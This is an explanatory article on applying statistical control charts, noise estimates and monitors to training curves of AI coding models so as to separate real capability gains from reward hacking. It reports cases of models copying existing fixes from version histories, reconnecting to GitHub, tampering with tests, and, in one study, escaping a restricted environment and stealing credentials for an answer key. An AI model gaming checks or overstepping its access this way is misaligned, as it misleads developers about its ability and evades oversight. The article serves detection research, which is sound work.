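# Using control charts to tell real capability gains from metric gaming during AI training

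## Rising scores, metric gaming and the idea of a control chart

A control chart is a graph of repeated measurements of a process, with limits calculated from the process's past variation. It helps people separate routine ups and downs from changes that call for an explanation. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s, and hospitals adopted them later. Training an AI model also produces a long series of scores, and the people who run the training have to decide what a rise in those scores means. The model may have become more capable, or it may have learned a way to score well that has little to do with the ability the score is meant to measure.

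Suppose a developer trains a model to repair bugs in existing software. Automatic tests check each attempted repair, and the share that pass rises during training. The pass rate alone can't show whether the model is solving more of the problems or has learned to get past the tests some other way, because a pass counts the same in either case. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training models to act as agents, documents an example of the second. On a task from Django, a widely used web framework, the model's working environment still contained the project's version history. The model used a history command to retrieve the existing fix, then modified the function and checked the result.

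### What reinforcement learning does to a model

The curve comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing from those probabilities. It can therefore give many different answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning depends on this variety.

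At each training step, the model makes several attempts at each of a batch of tasks. For a coding model, one attempt is a whole working session of commands, file inspections and edits that ends in a changed program. Researchers call it a rollout or a trajectory. The scoring procedure then gives each attempt a number, the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Finally, an update slightly changes the model's internal parameters. In one common scheme, whether the update makes attempt $i$ more or less likely, and how strongly, depends on $r_i - \bar{r}$, the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that task. If two of eight attempts at a bug pass, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the two passing sessions more likely, each with a weight of 0.75, and the six failing ones less likely, each with a weight of 0.25. If one of the passing sessions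 copied its answer, it still gets a weight of 0.75, because the formula has no term for how the model arrived at the fix.

Developers plot the average reward at each training step. At intervals they also save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and run it on a held-out evaluation, a set of tasks that training never used. Held-out tasks guard against a model that has merely memorised its training tasks, but they do little against a shortcut that also works on new tasks. The copying in *Maco-RL* appeared in both training and evaluation sessions. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, notes that the official environments for SWE-Bench, a standard collection of real software bugs, still contained the correct fixes in their version histories, which could teach a model to look them up during training and inflate its evaluation score afterwards.

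### Proxy scores, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A test suite stands in for a harder measurement of whether the software now does what its users want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives three examples of such stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. A proxy score is a stand-in measure that training pushes up. A reference score is a measure of the intended ability that is independent of the proxy and is not optimised in training. Experienced programmers' verdicts on a random sample of the model's repairs would be a reference score, as long as those verdicts never feed into the reward.

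*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as $\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$, where $r^*$ is what the developers actually want from an output and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy reward. Nobody observes $r^*$, so the gap has to be estimated, and a reference score is one way to do that. The source of the gap depends on the kind of training. When the reward comes from human preferences, developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. That model combines many considerations into one number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise the number by itself. Rewards from tests or answer checkers cover only the final result, so a guess can earn the same mark as a sound derivation, even though these rewards look more objective.

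Metric gaming means raising the proxy score in ways that do not improve the intended ability. In reinforcement learning it is usually called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues use the term when optimisation raises the proxy while degrading the true objective. A broader definition also covers runs where the proxy rises and the ability stays flat, which matter just as much to someone interpreting a training curve. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Rogero retells an episode at OpenAI in which a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models learned to mention them.

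Economists met the general problem earlier. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart discussed central banks that had set targets for the money supply. The targets relied on past statistical relationships, which broke down most severely for the quantities the banks had targeted. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording of Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart later called it a "humorous, throwaway line", in an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, goes back to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing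 of British universities.

Reinforcement learning applies this sort of pressure at every step of a run. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early on, but stronger optimisation then moves the model toward unusual outputs that the evaluator was never built to judge, where the relationship fails. If that account is right, a run can begin with real gains and later drift into gaming while the score keeps rising smoothly.

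### A case from the Qwen Team

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, published unusually clear figures on such a run in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on repair tasks it had built from real changes to public software projects. Every task came with tests that had to fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. As a precaution, the team had already removed later changes from the version histories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it.

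It then compared training with and without a monitor. The monitor checked each session's commands, network accesses and edits for signs of a shortcut, such as searching online for the original fix, and training penalised the sessions it flagged. An AI reviewer kept inspecting fresh sessions so that the team could add new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The results divide passing attempts into flagged ones and clean ones, where the monitor found nothing. Adding the two gives the pass rate a developer without a monitor would have seen.

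| Benchmark | Training run | Clean passes (%) | Flagged passes (%) | Ordinary pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Without monitor | 36.49 | 41.35 | 77.84 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | With monitor | 64.98 | 0.70 | 65.68 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Without monitor | 50.73 | 23.76 | 74.49 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | With monitor | 66.33 | 0.84 | 67.17 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Without monitor | 33.43 | 20.61 | 54.04 |
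| SWE-Bench Pro | With monitor | 50.27 | 0.13 | 50.40 |

A developer choosing by the ordinary pass rate would have picked the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks, where it led by about 12, 7 and 4 percentage points, even though the monitored model had the higher rate of clean passes on each. The training curves also show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts, and that the clean rate dropped sharply late in the run.

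The team's data also suggest how a shortcut gets its foothold. In one analysis of training sessions, the model retrieved solution files in only 4.32% of its attempts, but 72.34% of those attempts passed, against 59.99% overall. Tampering with the tests paid badly by comparison, with a pass rate of 47.29%. An algorithm that strengthens whatever passes will tend to favour the first habit over the second. (The correlation behind the first figure is weak, and sessions of that kind may simply have fallen on easier tasks.)

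"Clean" here means only that the monitor found nothing. In the unmonitored run, every flagged pass counts as a failure, although the model could presumably have solved some of those problems without a shortcut, so 36.49% probably understates its ability. In the monitored run, the monitor's verdict was part of the reward, so the clean rate no longer qualifies as a reference score: training could reinforce any shortcut that the monitor missed. The 28-point difference between the two clean rates on SWE-Bench Verified is therefore less reliable than it looks. A more informative figure, which needs no comparison between runs, is that more than half of all passes on that benchmark in the unmonitored run came from sessions with a recognised shortcut.

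The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), an earlier report from the same team, describes gaming that emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning, as the model grew more capable. The developers had removed the usual leaks from the training environments before they began, but the model used methods they had not blocked. It started to reconnect its local copy of a project to GitHub, the site that hosts the originals, or to download the project's history with general-purpose tools.

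Metric gaming is also worth catching during training because a model that learns it may also learn more serious misbehaviour. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 environments they knew to be open to reward hacking. Besides cheating on coding tasks, the model broke out of its restricted environment in simulated security exercises and stole credentials to get at an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack. The researchers write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking.

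### Shewhart's chart

Control charts were made to detect when a steady process changes for an identifiable reason. In the early 1920s Western Electric was manufacturing telephone equipment for the Bell System, the company that ran most of the American network. Inspectors reported the percentage of defective apparatus, which varied from one report to the next. Engineers who adjusted production after every bad figure were often reacting to chance, and their adjustments added more variation. On 16 May 1924 (the date given in the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency), the physicist Walter Shewhart sent his superior a short memorandum with a sketch of a new kind of inspection report. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints Shewhart's text, in which he wrote that the report was designed to indicate whether the observed variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant.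 The sketch had limit lines above and below the average, at a distance set by the process's ordinary variation. According to a biography by Managers-Net, Shewhart wrote "this point indicates trouble" beside a point above the upper line.

The sketch relied on a distinction between two kinds of variation, which *Statistical Process Control* (Mohammed, 2024) illustrates with handwriting. Seven copies of the letter "a", written one after another with the same hand and pen, all differ slightly. This is common-cause variation, the routine scatter of an unchanged process, and it would be a mistake to pick out the best of the seven and try to learn from it. An eighth "a" looks plainly different because Mohammed wrote it with the other hand. This is special-cause variation, which is worth investigating. *A History of the Chart for Individual Values* (Wheeler, 2024) explains that limits three standard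 deviations from the average filter out nearly all routine variation, so a point beyond them probably marks a real change in the process.

Control charts are attractive for AI training because a pass rate, like a percentage of defective telephones, is a proportion computed repeatedly from samples. It fluctuates even when the model stays the same, and developers may be tempted to look for a cause behind each fluctuation. A shortcut that a model discovers halfway through a run looks very much like a special cause. With a chart, developers would also have to decide what counts as a signal before they see a result they like.

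Even in the factory, a signal on the chart was ambiguous. A sudden fall in the percentage of defects could mean better telephones or laxer inspectors. Mohammed notes that a special cause may be favourable or unfavourable, and that finding it takes detective work after the chart has signalled. This ambiguity is central in a training run, because a real gain and a successful exploit both raise the pass rate. Few published studies have tried Shewhart's charts on this task, so most of the evidence comes from related methods that track scores, gaps or known exploits over time. It bears on whether a control chart can detect that something in a training run has changed and, if so, whether one can tell from the chart that the change was a real improvement.

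## How a control chart separates signal from noise

In common-cause variation, the routine scatter of an unchanged process, each score is $x_t = \mu + e_t$, where the average $\mu$ stays fixed and the errors $e_t$ all come from one unchanging distribution. The likely range of the next score is therefore predictable, though its exact value is not. A special cause disrupts this pattern by shifting the average, changing the spread or throwing off a single score.

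Mohammed explains that investigation helps with a special cause, but reducing common-cause variation requires changing the process itself. When a language model takes a coding test, the random sampling of its tokens is a common cause of variation in its score. A developer can reduce that variation by testing on more tasks, but investigating why one checkpoint scored two points above the last will usually not turn up a specific cause.

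Whether a cause counts as special depends on how broadly the process is defined. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), red lights are part of the ordinary variation in a commuter's travel time, while a car crash is a special cause. For an insurer with a million drivers, however, crashes are routine. IHI also says that people without a chart make two mistakes, treating an ordinary result as a unique event or dismissing a special one as normal. Wider limits make the first mistake less common and the second more common.

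### Building a chart from twelve scores

The simplest chart for a series of single numbers is the individuals chart, or XmR chart, where X stands for the individual values and mR for the moving range, the absolute difference between one value and the next. Imagine that a developer saves twelve checkpoints during a stretch of training in which the pass rate seems to have levelled off, and runs each one on the same 500 tasks. These scores are invented:

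| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (%) | 62 | 64 | 65 | 63 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 64 | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| Moving range | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The centre line is the average score, $\bar{x} = 756/12 = 63$. The eleven moving ranges add up to 22, so their average is $\overline{mR} = 2.0$. The control limits, with the constants from SPC for Excel's *How Much Data Do I Need to Calculate Control Limits?*, are

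$$\bar{x} \pm 2.66\,\overline{mR} = 63 \pm 5.32,$$

or about 57.7 and 68.3. The moving ranges get a chart of their own, with an upper limit of $3.27\,\overline{mR} = 6.5$, which catches sudden jumps between neighbours.

The constant 2.66 is $3/1.128$, and it converts the average moving range into an estimate of three standard deviations. Two independent values from a normal distribution (the bell curve) differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average, so dividing the average moving range by 1.128 gives an estimate of the standard deviation $\sigma$, here 1.77 points.

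All twelve scores fall inside the limits. If checkpoint 13 scored 67, it would be the best result so far and four points above average, but it would still be inside the limits and so consistent with noise. A score of 70 would fall outside them and count as a signal.

Estimating the spread from the differences between neighbouring scores (the moving ranges), rather than from the standard deviation of all twelve scores, matters when the baseline itself contains a change. In this example it doesn't, and the two estimates nearly agree (1.71 against 1.77). Suppose instead that each of the last six scores were ten points higher, as if the model had found a shortcut halfway through. The average would be 68 and the overall standard deviation 5.8, so limits based on it would run from about 51 to 85 and the jump would go undetected. Only one of the eleven moving ranges contains the jump, so their average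 would rise to just 2.9. The limits would then be 60.3 and 75.7, and two scores would fall outside them. *Calculating Shewhart Limits*, a textbook appendix, adds a step in which any moving range above its own limit is discarded, once, and the limits are recalculated. That would remove the jump from the estimate of routine variation, and six of the twelve scores would become signals.

Replying to readers of his column *Individual Charts Done Right and Wrong*, Wheeler (2010) defends moving ranges on the grounds that the overall standard deviation assumes the data are homogeneous, which is what the chart is supposed to examine. One reader objected that in 16 years he had never met real data where only one of the two methods flagged an outlier. Wheeler answered that the data in the column were such a case. Moving ranges are the safer choice for a training run, where a change in the middle of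 the baseline is quite likely.

People easily confuse control limits, which describe where individual scores fall, with targets and confidence intervals. A target is a number that someone chooses. If the developer wanted a pass rate of 75%, the process above would miss that target at every checkpoint while remaining stable. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. For these twelve scores the usual 95% interval runs from 61.9 to 64.1, and four of the scores lie outside it even though the process is stable. More data shrinks that interval towards a single value, but only makes the position of the control limits more certain.

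### Charts for proportions

Proportions such as a pass rate have a chart of their own, the p-chart. If each of $n$ tasks has the same chance of passing and the tasks are independent, the binomial distribution fixes the spread in advance. With $\bar{p}$ as the average proportion in the baseline, the limits are

$$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}}.$$

For a pass rate of 63% on 500 tasks they come to 56.5% and 69.5%, close to what the moving ranges gave.

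With large samples, a p-chart's limits can be too narrow. On 5,000 tasks the same formula gives limits of about 61% and 65%. If the scores still varied as much as in the table, because something besides the sampling of tasks was moving them between checkpoints, two of the twelve would count as signals on an ordinary stretch of training. The p-chart can't allow for this extra routine variation because its limits come from a formula, not from the observed scatter. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) describes Wheeler's alternative of plotting the proportions on an individuals chart, and considers it sound as long as the differences between samples reflect only common causes and sampling error. Rare events, which most samples do not contain, need a different treatment.

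### Run rules, baseline and monitoring

A change can be real and still leave every point inside the limits. People who use control charts therefore also look for patterns that a stable process seldom produces. Western Electric published an influential set of such run rules in 1956. Mohammed gives five that are common in health care:

- one point outside the control limits;
- eight or more points in a row on the same side of the centre line;
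- six points in a row that all rise or all fall;
- two out of three successive points in the outer third of the chart, close to a control limit;
- fifteen points in a row in the inner third, close to the centre line.

The second rule uses the same arithmetic as coin tossing. If a stable process is equally likely to land on either side of the line, the chance that eight given points all land on the same side is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or about 0.8%. Eight is a convention, and other authors use seven or nine. The last rule flags scores that barely move, because they may mean that the limits came from the wrong data or that an evaluation script keeps returning a stored result.

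Each extra run rule can also raise false alarms. For that reason, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter from an online textbook, advises against adding run rules during live monitoring and recommends other charts for catching small changes.

Live monitoring is the second of two phases. In Phase I, analysts collect a fixed set of past data, plot it, investigate anything unusual and calculate limits from what remains. In Phase II, they freeze those limits and judge each new point as it arrives. Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that researchers neglect Phase I, although most of the learning about a process happens then. They also warn against deleting inconvenient values. An analyst may remove a point after tracing it to a specific cause, such as a crashed test server, but removing valid data biases the limits. Before Phase II starts, the team should write down whether it will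 respond to a signal by stopping the process, inspecting it or watching it more closely.

If developers recalculate the control limits with every new checkpoint during AI training, a slow drift widens the limits that are supposed to detect it.

### How long a chart takes to signal

The standard way to rate a chart is its average run length, the mean number of points plotted before it signals. A good chart has a long one while nothing has changed and a short one after a change. For a chart with three-sigma limits and independent, normally distributed points, the chance that a single point falls outside the limits after the average has moved by $\delta$ standard deviations is

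$$P(\delta) = 1 - \Phi(3-\delta) + \Phi(-3-\delta),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The average run length is $1/P(\delta)$. With no shift, $P = 0.0027$ and the chart gives one false alarm in about 370 points. After a shift of one standard deviation, $P = 0.0228$ and the average wait is about 44 points.

Actual run lengths vary widely around these averages. A chart that averages 370 points between false alarms still has a 24% chance of at least one in its first 100 points. Detecting a one-sigma shift, which is a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the invented example, takes an average of 44 points, and few training runs have that many checkpoints left.

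Plotting the average of several measurements helps a control chart detect small shifts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that a chart of averages of five measurements catches a one-sigma shift after about 4.5 points, or 22 measurements. The benefit is limited for a model, because averaging five evaluations of one checkpoint reduces the randomness of testing but not any routine variation between checkpoints.

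### Charts with a memory

A Shewhart chart judges each point by its position alone and forgets the ones before it. Two later designs accumulate evidence. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It first converts each score to standard units, $y_t = (x_t - \mu)/\sigma$, and then keeps two running totals:

$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - y_t - k).$$

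The first total, $C^+$, grows when scores run high, and the second grows when they run low. Both start at zero, and the chart signals when either exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the size of the shift to be detected. Common settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, which suit a shift of one standard deviation. While nothing has changed, the allowance lowers each total by half a unit per point on average, though neither can fall below zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, $C^+$ grows by half a unit per point on average, so it takes roughly ten points to reach five.

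Suppose the next six invented checkpoints score somewhat higher than the baseline:

| Checkpoint | Pass rate (%) | $y_t$ | $C_t^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 66 | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| 14 | 65 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| 15 | 67 | 2.26 | 3.58 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.56 | 3.64 |
| 17 | 66 | 1.69 | 4.83 |
| 18 | 67 | 2.26 | 6.59 |

The CUSUM signals at checkpoint 18, although no score reaches the upper limit of 68.3 and the eight-in-a-row rule would need two more high scores. The CUSUM total was last at zero just before checkpoint 13, so investigators can start there. The scores since then average 65.8, which is an estimate of the new level.

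The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, is easier to explain. It plots a smoothed score,

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1},$$

starting from $z_0 = \mu$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the newest score has a weight of 20%, and the weight of each older one shrinks by a fifth with every step. The limits at the $t$-th point are

$$\mu \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}.$$

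The EWMA's control limits start close to the center line and widen to a constant distance from it. With $L = 2.938$, the EWMA of the six new scores rises above its upper limit by about 0.01 percentage points at checkpoint 15, falls back below it, and rises above it again at checkpoint 17.

It would be wrong to conclude that the EWMA is the faster chart. As Zwetsloot and colleagues point out, an earlier alarm on a single data set may just be an earlier false alarm. A fair comparison needs average run lengths, and the textbook chapter supplies them:

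| Shift in the average (in $\sigma$) | Shewhart individuals chart | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | EWMA ($\lambda=0.2$, $L=2.938$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

The CUSUM chart detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 points, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects a three-sigma shift slightly faster. It is also better at catching brief disturbances, so Zwetsloot and colleagues support running it alongside one of the other two.

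Users can make the CUSUM more sensitive after a restart by setting both totals to $h/2$ instead of zero. This head start cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.38 points to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430. A developer who has just blocked a shortcut and resumed training might want this in case the fix did not work.

The table's figures assume that the shift occurs at the very start of monitoring, but Zwetsloot and colleagues consider it more informative to test charts on later changes. They also argue that not every change deserves a quick alarm, and that users should decide which shifts matter in practice and make the chart less sensitive to the rest.

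Small shifts may matter a lot for metric gaming, though. Even if retrieving solution files caused the whole 12-percentage-point advantage of the Qwen sessions that did it, the behavior is so rare that it would raise the overall pass rate by only about half a percentage point, less than a third of a standard deviation in the invented example. The CUSUM takes 38 plotted points on average to detect even a shift of half a standard deviation, so a chart of the pass rate alone would probably miss the early spread of this behavior.

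### What the calculations assume

A control chart needs a baseline period when the process was stable. This is the hardest condition to meet in AI training, because the model is supposed to change.

The points should also be nearly independent, but neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so some correlation is likely. Positive autocorrelation, where a high score tends to follow a high score, makes the moving ranges too small and the limits too narrow. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is $\rho$, the moving-range method gives an estimate of $\sigma$ that is about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the true value. With $\rho = 0.5$, the supposed three-sigma limits lie only 2.1 standard deviations from the average. In normally distributed data, about one point in 29 would then fall outside them, instead of one in 370.

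A chemical-process engineer who commented on Wheeler's 2010 column had this problem, and his points swung out of the limits "all the time". Wheeler replied that autocorrelation is one more sign that a process is changing. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the more usual remedy, fitting a time-series model and charting the residuals, which are the differences between its predictions and the actual values. Wheeler's answer makes sense in a factory, where the engineer can hope to remove the cause. Charting residuals fits training better, because nobody can remove the resemblance between successive checkpoints.

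Limits from a short baseline are also unreliable. IHI accepts trial limits from 12 points but recommends 20 to 30 before relying on them, and Mohammed recommends 20 to 25. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform as well as it should in theory. The limits of 57.7 and 68.3 above are provisional by any of these standards.

### Are the limits probability statements?

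Statisticians have argued for decades about what three-sigma limits mean. In a 2000 review of the field's controversies, Woodall called such disputes frequent and "often very intense". One he listed was over how control charts relate to hypothesis tests.

Each new point on a control chart can be read as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the process has not changed, and a point outside the limits rejects it with a false-alarm probability of 0.0027. That probability assumes normally distributed data. If the data follow a different distribution, then on this reading the limits should be based on that distribution once it has been identified.

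The opposing view is that the limits are an economic rule of thumb. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, Shewhart chose three sigma from experience with many industrial processes, because it roughly balanced the cost of searching for causes that did not exist against the cost of missing real ones. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to popularise Shewhart's methods, likewise refused to attach an exact probability to a signal. Wheeler (2019), in *The Normality Myth*, calls the supposed need for normal data the oldest myth about these charts. Wheeler argues in Quality Digest that the exact share of routine values inside the limits hardly matters as long as it is close to 100%, and that anything above 98% is conservative. Many distributions have a share above 98%, and JMP's *Probability Limits on Control Charts* gives 98.2% for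 a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and 100% for a uniform one.

Yet 98% is a lenient standard, because it allows one false alarm in 50 points, compared with one in 370 for normally distributed data. A reader of *The Normality Myth* simulated 10,000 values from the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and found 2.45% of them above the upper limit, or about one in 41. Another reader pointed out that drug manufacturers have to investigate and document every such point. Skewed data can also make the lower limit nearly useless, in which case the chart would miss a collapse in the score during training.

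Both sides of the debate over whether control limits need an assumed distribution can quote Shewhart. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite his 1931 book for an argument from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most one value in nine lies beyond three standard deviations, whatever the distribution. They cite his 1939 book for the corresponding probability under a normal distribution, about 0.003. Wheeler says Shewhart rejected the Chebyshev argument as not general enough. Zwetsloot and colleagues consider it premature to fit a distribution in Phase I, when nobody yet knows whether the process is stable. In Phase II, they argue, a normal model can be a useful approximation for comparing charts, and limits based on a better-fitting distribution usually detect changes better.

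That division seems right for AI training too. Average run lengths are useful for choosing between a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM, but a three-sigma chart's false-alarm rate of 0.0027 per point is not the probability that a particular signal is false. Suppose a process really changes once in every thousand points. On normal data, the chart would raise about 2.7 false alarms for each real change, so most of its signals would be false even if every assumption held. Real evaluation scores may not satisfy these assumptions, so a developer who wants to know a chart's false-alarm rate has to measure how much the scores vary when the model stays the same.

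## How much an evaluation score varies when nothing has changed

The most direct way to measure a score's routine variation is to test the same model repeatedly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this on the 500 software bugs of SWE-Bench Verified. They combined three coding models, two agent programs and two sampling settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 2 points. One model averaged 31.4%, but a single run could have scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%.

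Half of the combinations used a temperature of zero, at which the model always chooses the most likely token instead of picking partly by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation there than at the usual settings, although in theory every run should be identical. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware processes requests, can change one token early in a session and lead the agent to take different actions afterward. Short answers are probably steadier. In *WinDOM* (2026), a report on models that locate items on a computer screen, three evaluations of one checkpoint on different processors each gave 278 correct answers out of 510.

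### Prediction noise and data noise

Testing a model repeatedly on the same questions captures only part of the uncertainty in its score. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources. Prediction noise comes from the answers that the model happens to give to a fixed question. Data noise comes from the questions that happen to be in the test, since another 500 bugs of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder. Let $A$ be the result on a question $x$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and let $\epsilon$ stand for the random choices behind the answer. Then

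$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is the data variance, which measures how much the model's chance of passing differs from question to question. The second is the prediction variance, the average variance of the result on a single question. If the model passes question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities over $N$ questions, the equation becomes

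$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

The left side is the binomial variance that the p-chart uses. For 500 questions and an average of 50%, it gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, and three-sigma limits 6.7 points either side of the average. But the same average can come from very different sets of questions:

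| Chance of passing each question | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard deviation of repeated scores on the same 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half, 0% on the other half | 0.25 | 0 | 0 points |
| 80% on half, 20% on the other half | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.8 points |
| 50% on every question | 0 | 0.25 | 2.2 points |

In the top row, the score on this set never changes, because the model always solves the same 250 questions. Even a one-point fall would mean that something had changed, but a p-chart would not flag it. Its binomial limits allow for the variation from drawing 500 new questions each time, whereas a fixed evaluation set reuses the same questions.

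Real coding tests lie somewhere between the first two rows. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports five runs of 16 models on a set of programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs, pass or fail, for 79.7% of the problems. The SWE-Bench figures also support this. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 from the binomial formula. Limits based on the repeated runs would lie about 3.3 points from the average, compared with about 6.5 points for the p-chart's limits.

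The average reward at each training step has the opposite problem. Each step uses a fresh batch of tasks, so the average includes data noise, and the model makes several attempts at every task. With $N$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the batch average is the data variance divided by $N$ plus the prediction variance divided by $NK$. For 64 tasks like those in the table's middle row, with eight attempts at each, the standard deviation of the batch average is 4.1 points. Treating the 512 attempts as independent would give 2.2 points and set the limits only about half as wide as they should be. About one batch in nine would then fall outside them just because it contained more easy or hard tasks than usual.

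Developers can estimate prediction noise much more precisely if they keep the result on every question, not only the total. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the spread of the total scores had about 500 times the variance of one that measured the spread on each question and then averaged.

### Choosing what to repeat

Quality engineers set control limits from the scatter within subgroups, which are sets of measurements made under conditions that should be equivalent. For an AI model, choosing a subgroup means deciding what to repeat, which depends on what the developer wants to know.

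| Question | What to repeat | Variation inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Do two checkpoints differ on these tasks? | Evaluations of one checkpoint | Prediction noise |
| Has something unusual happened in this training run? | Evaluations of successive checkpoints on the same tasks | Prediction noise and ordinary movement between checkpoints |
| Is one training recipe better than another? | Whole training runs | Prediction noise and differences between runs |
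| Would a gain carry over to other tasks of this kind? | The sampling of tasks, usually by calculation | Data noise, plus whatever prediction noise remains |

The screen-reading model's three evaluations agreed exactly, so control limits based on them would have no width. Any later checkpoint with even one more correct answer would count as a signal, although separate training runs of the same recipe differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points. An individuals chart on a fixed set of tasks is a reasonable default for monitoring a run in progress, because its moving ranges include testing noise and the ordinary movement from one checkpoint to the next, but not data noise.

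When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for these choices. A grader that never changes mostly shifts all the scores on a control chart together, so the control limits remain usable. Replacing the grader halfway through a run introduces a special cause, and the developer then needs a new baseline.

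### Noise between checkpoints

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence directly measured how much scores change between checkpoints during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters, the highest and lowest accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, differed by 1.7 points. The model was learning slowly by then, so most of that variation was presumably routine.

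They then compared four ways of measuring noise. For the first two, they trained ten models that differed only in their random starting parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. They averaged each model's scores over its last checkpoints and took the standard deviation across the models in each group. The third measure was the average step-to-step change in score over a whole training run, after subtracting the net improvement. The fourth, which needed the least compute, was the standard deviation of the scores from the last $n$ checkpoints of one run, divided by their mean.

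Across benchmarks, the variation between checkpoints closely tracked the other measures of noise, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for starting parameters, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for the whole run (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). A developer can therefore use saved checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy, without repeating a training run. But the correlation doesn't mean the different kinds of noise are equal in size. A benchmark whose scores vary by one point between checkpoints might vary by half a point or by two points between runs, and limits for comparing runs should be based on the variation between runs.

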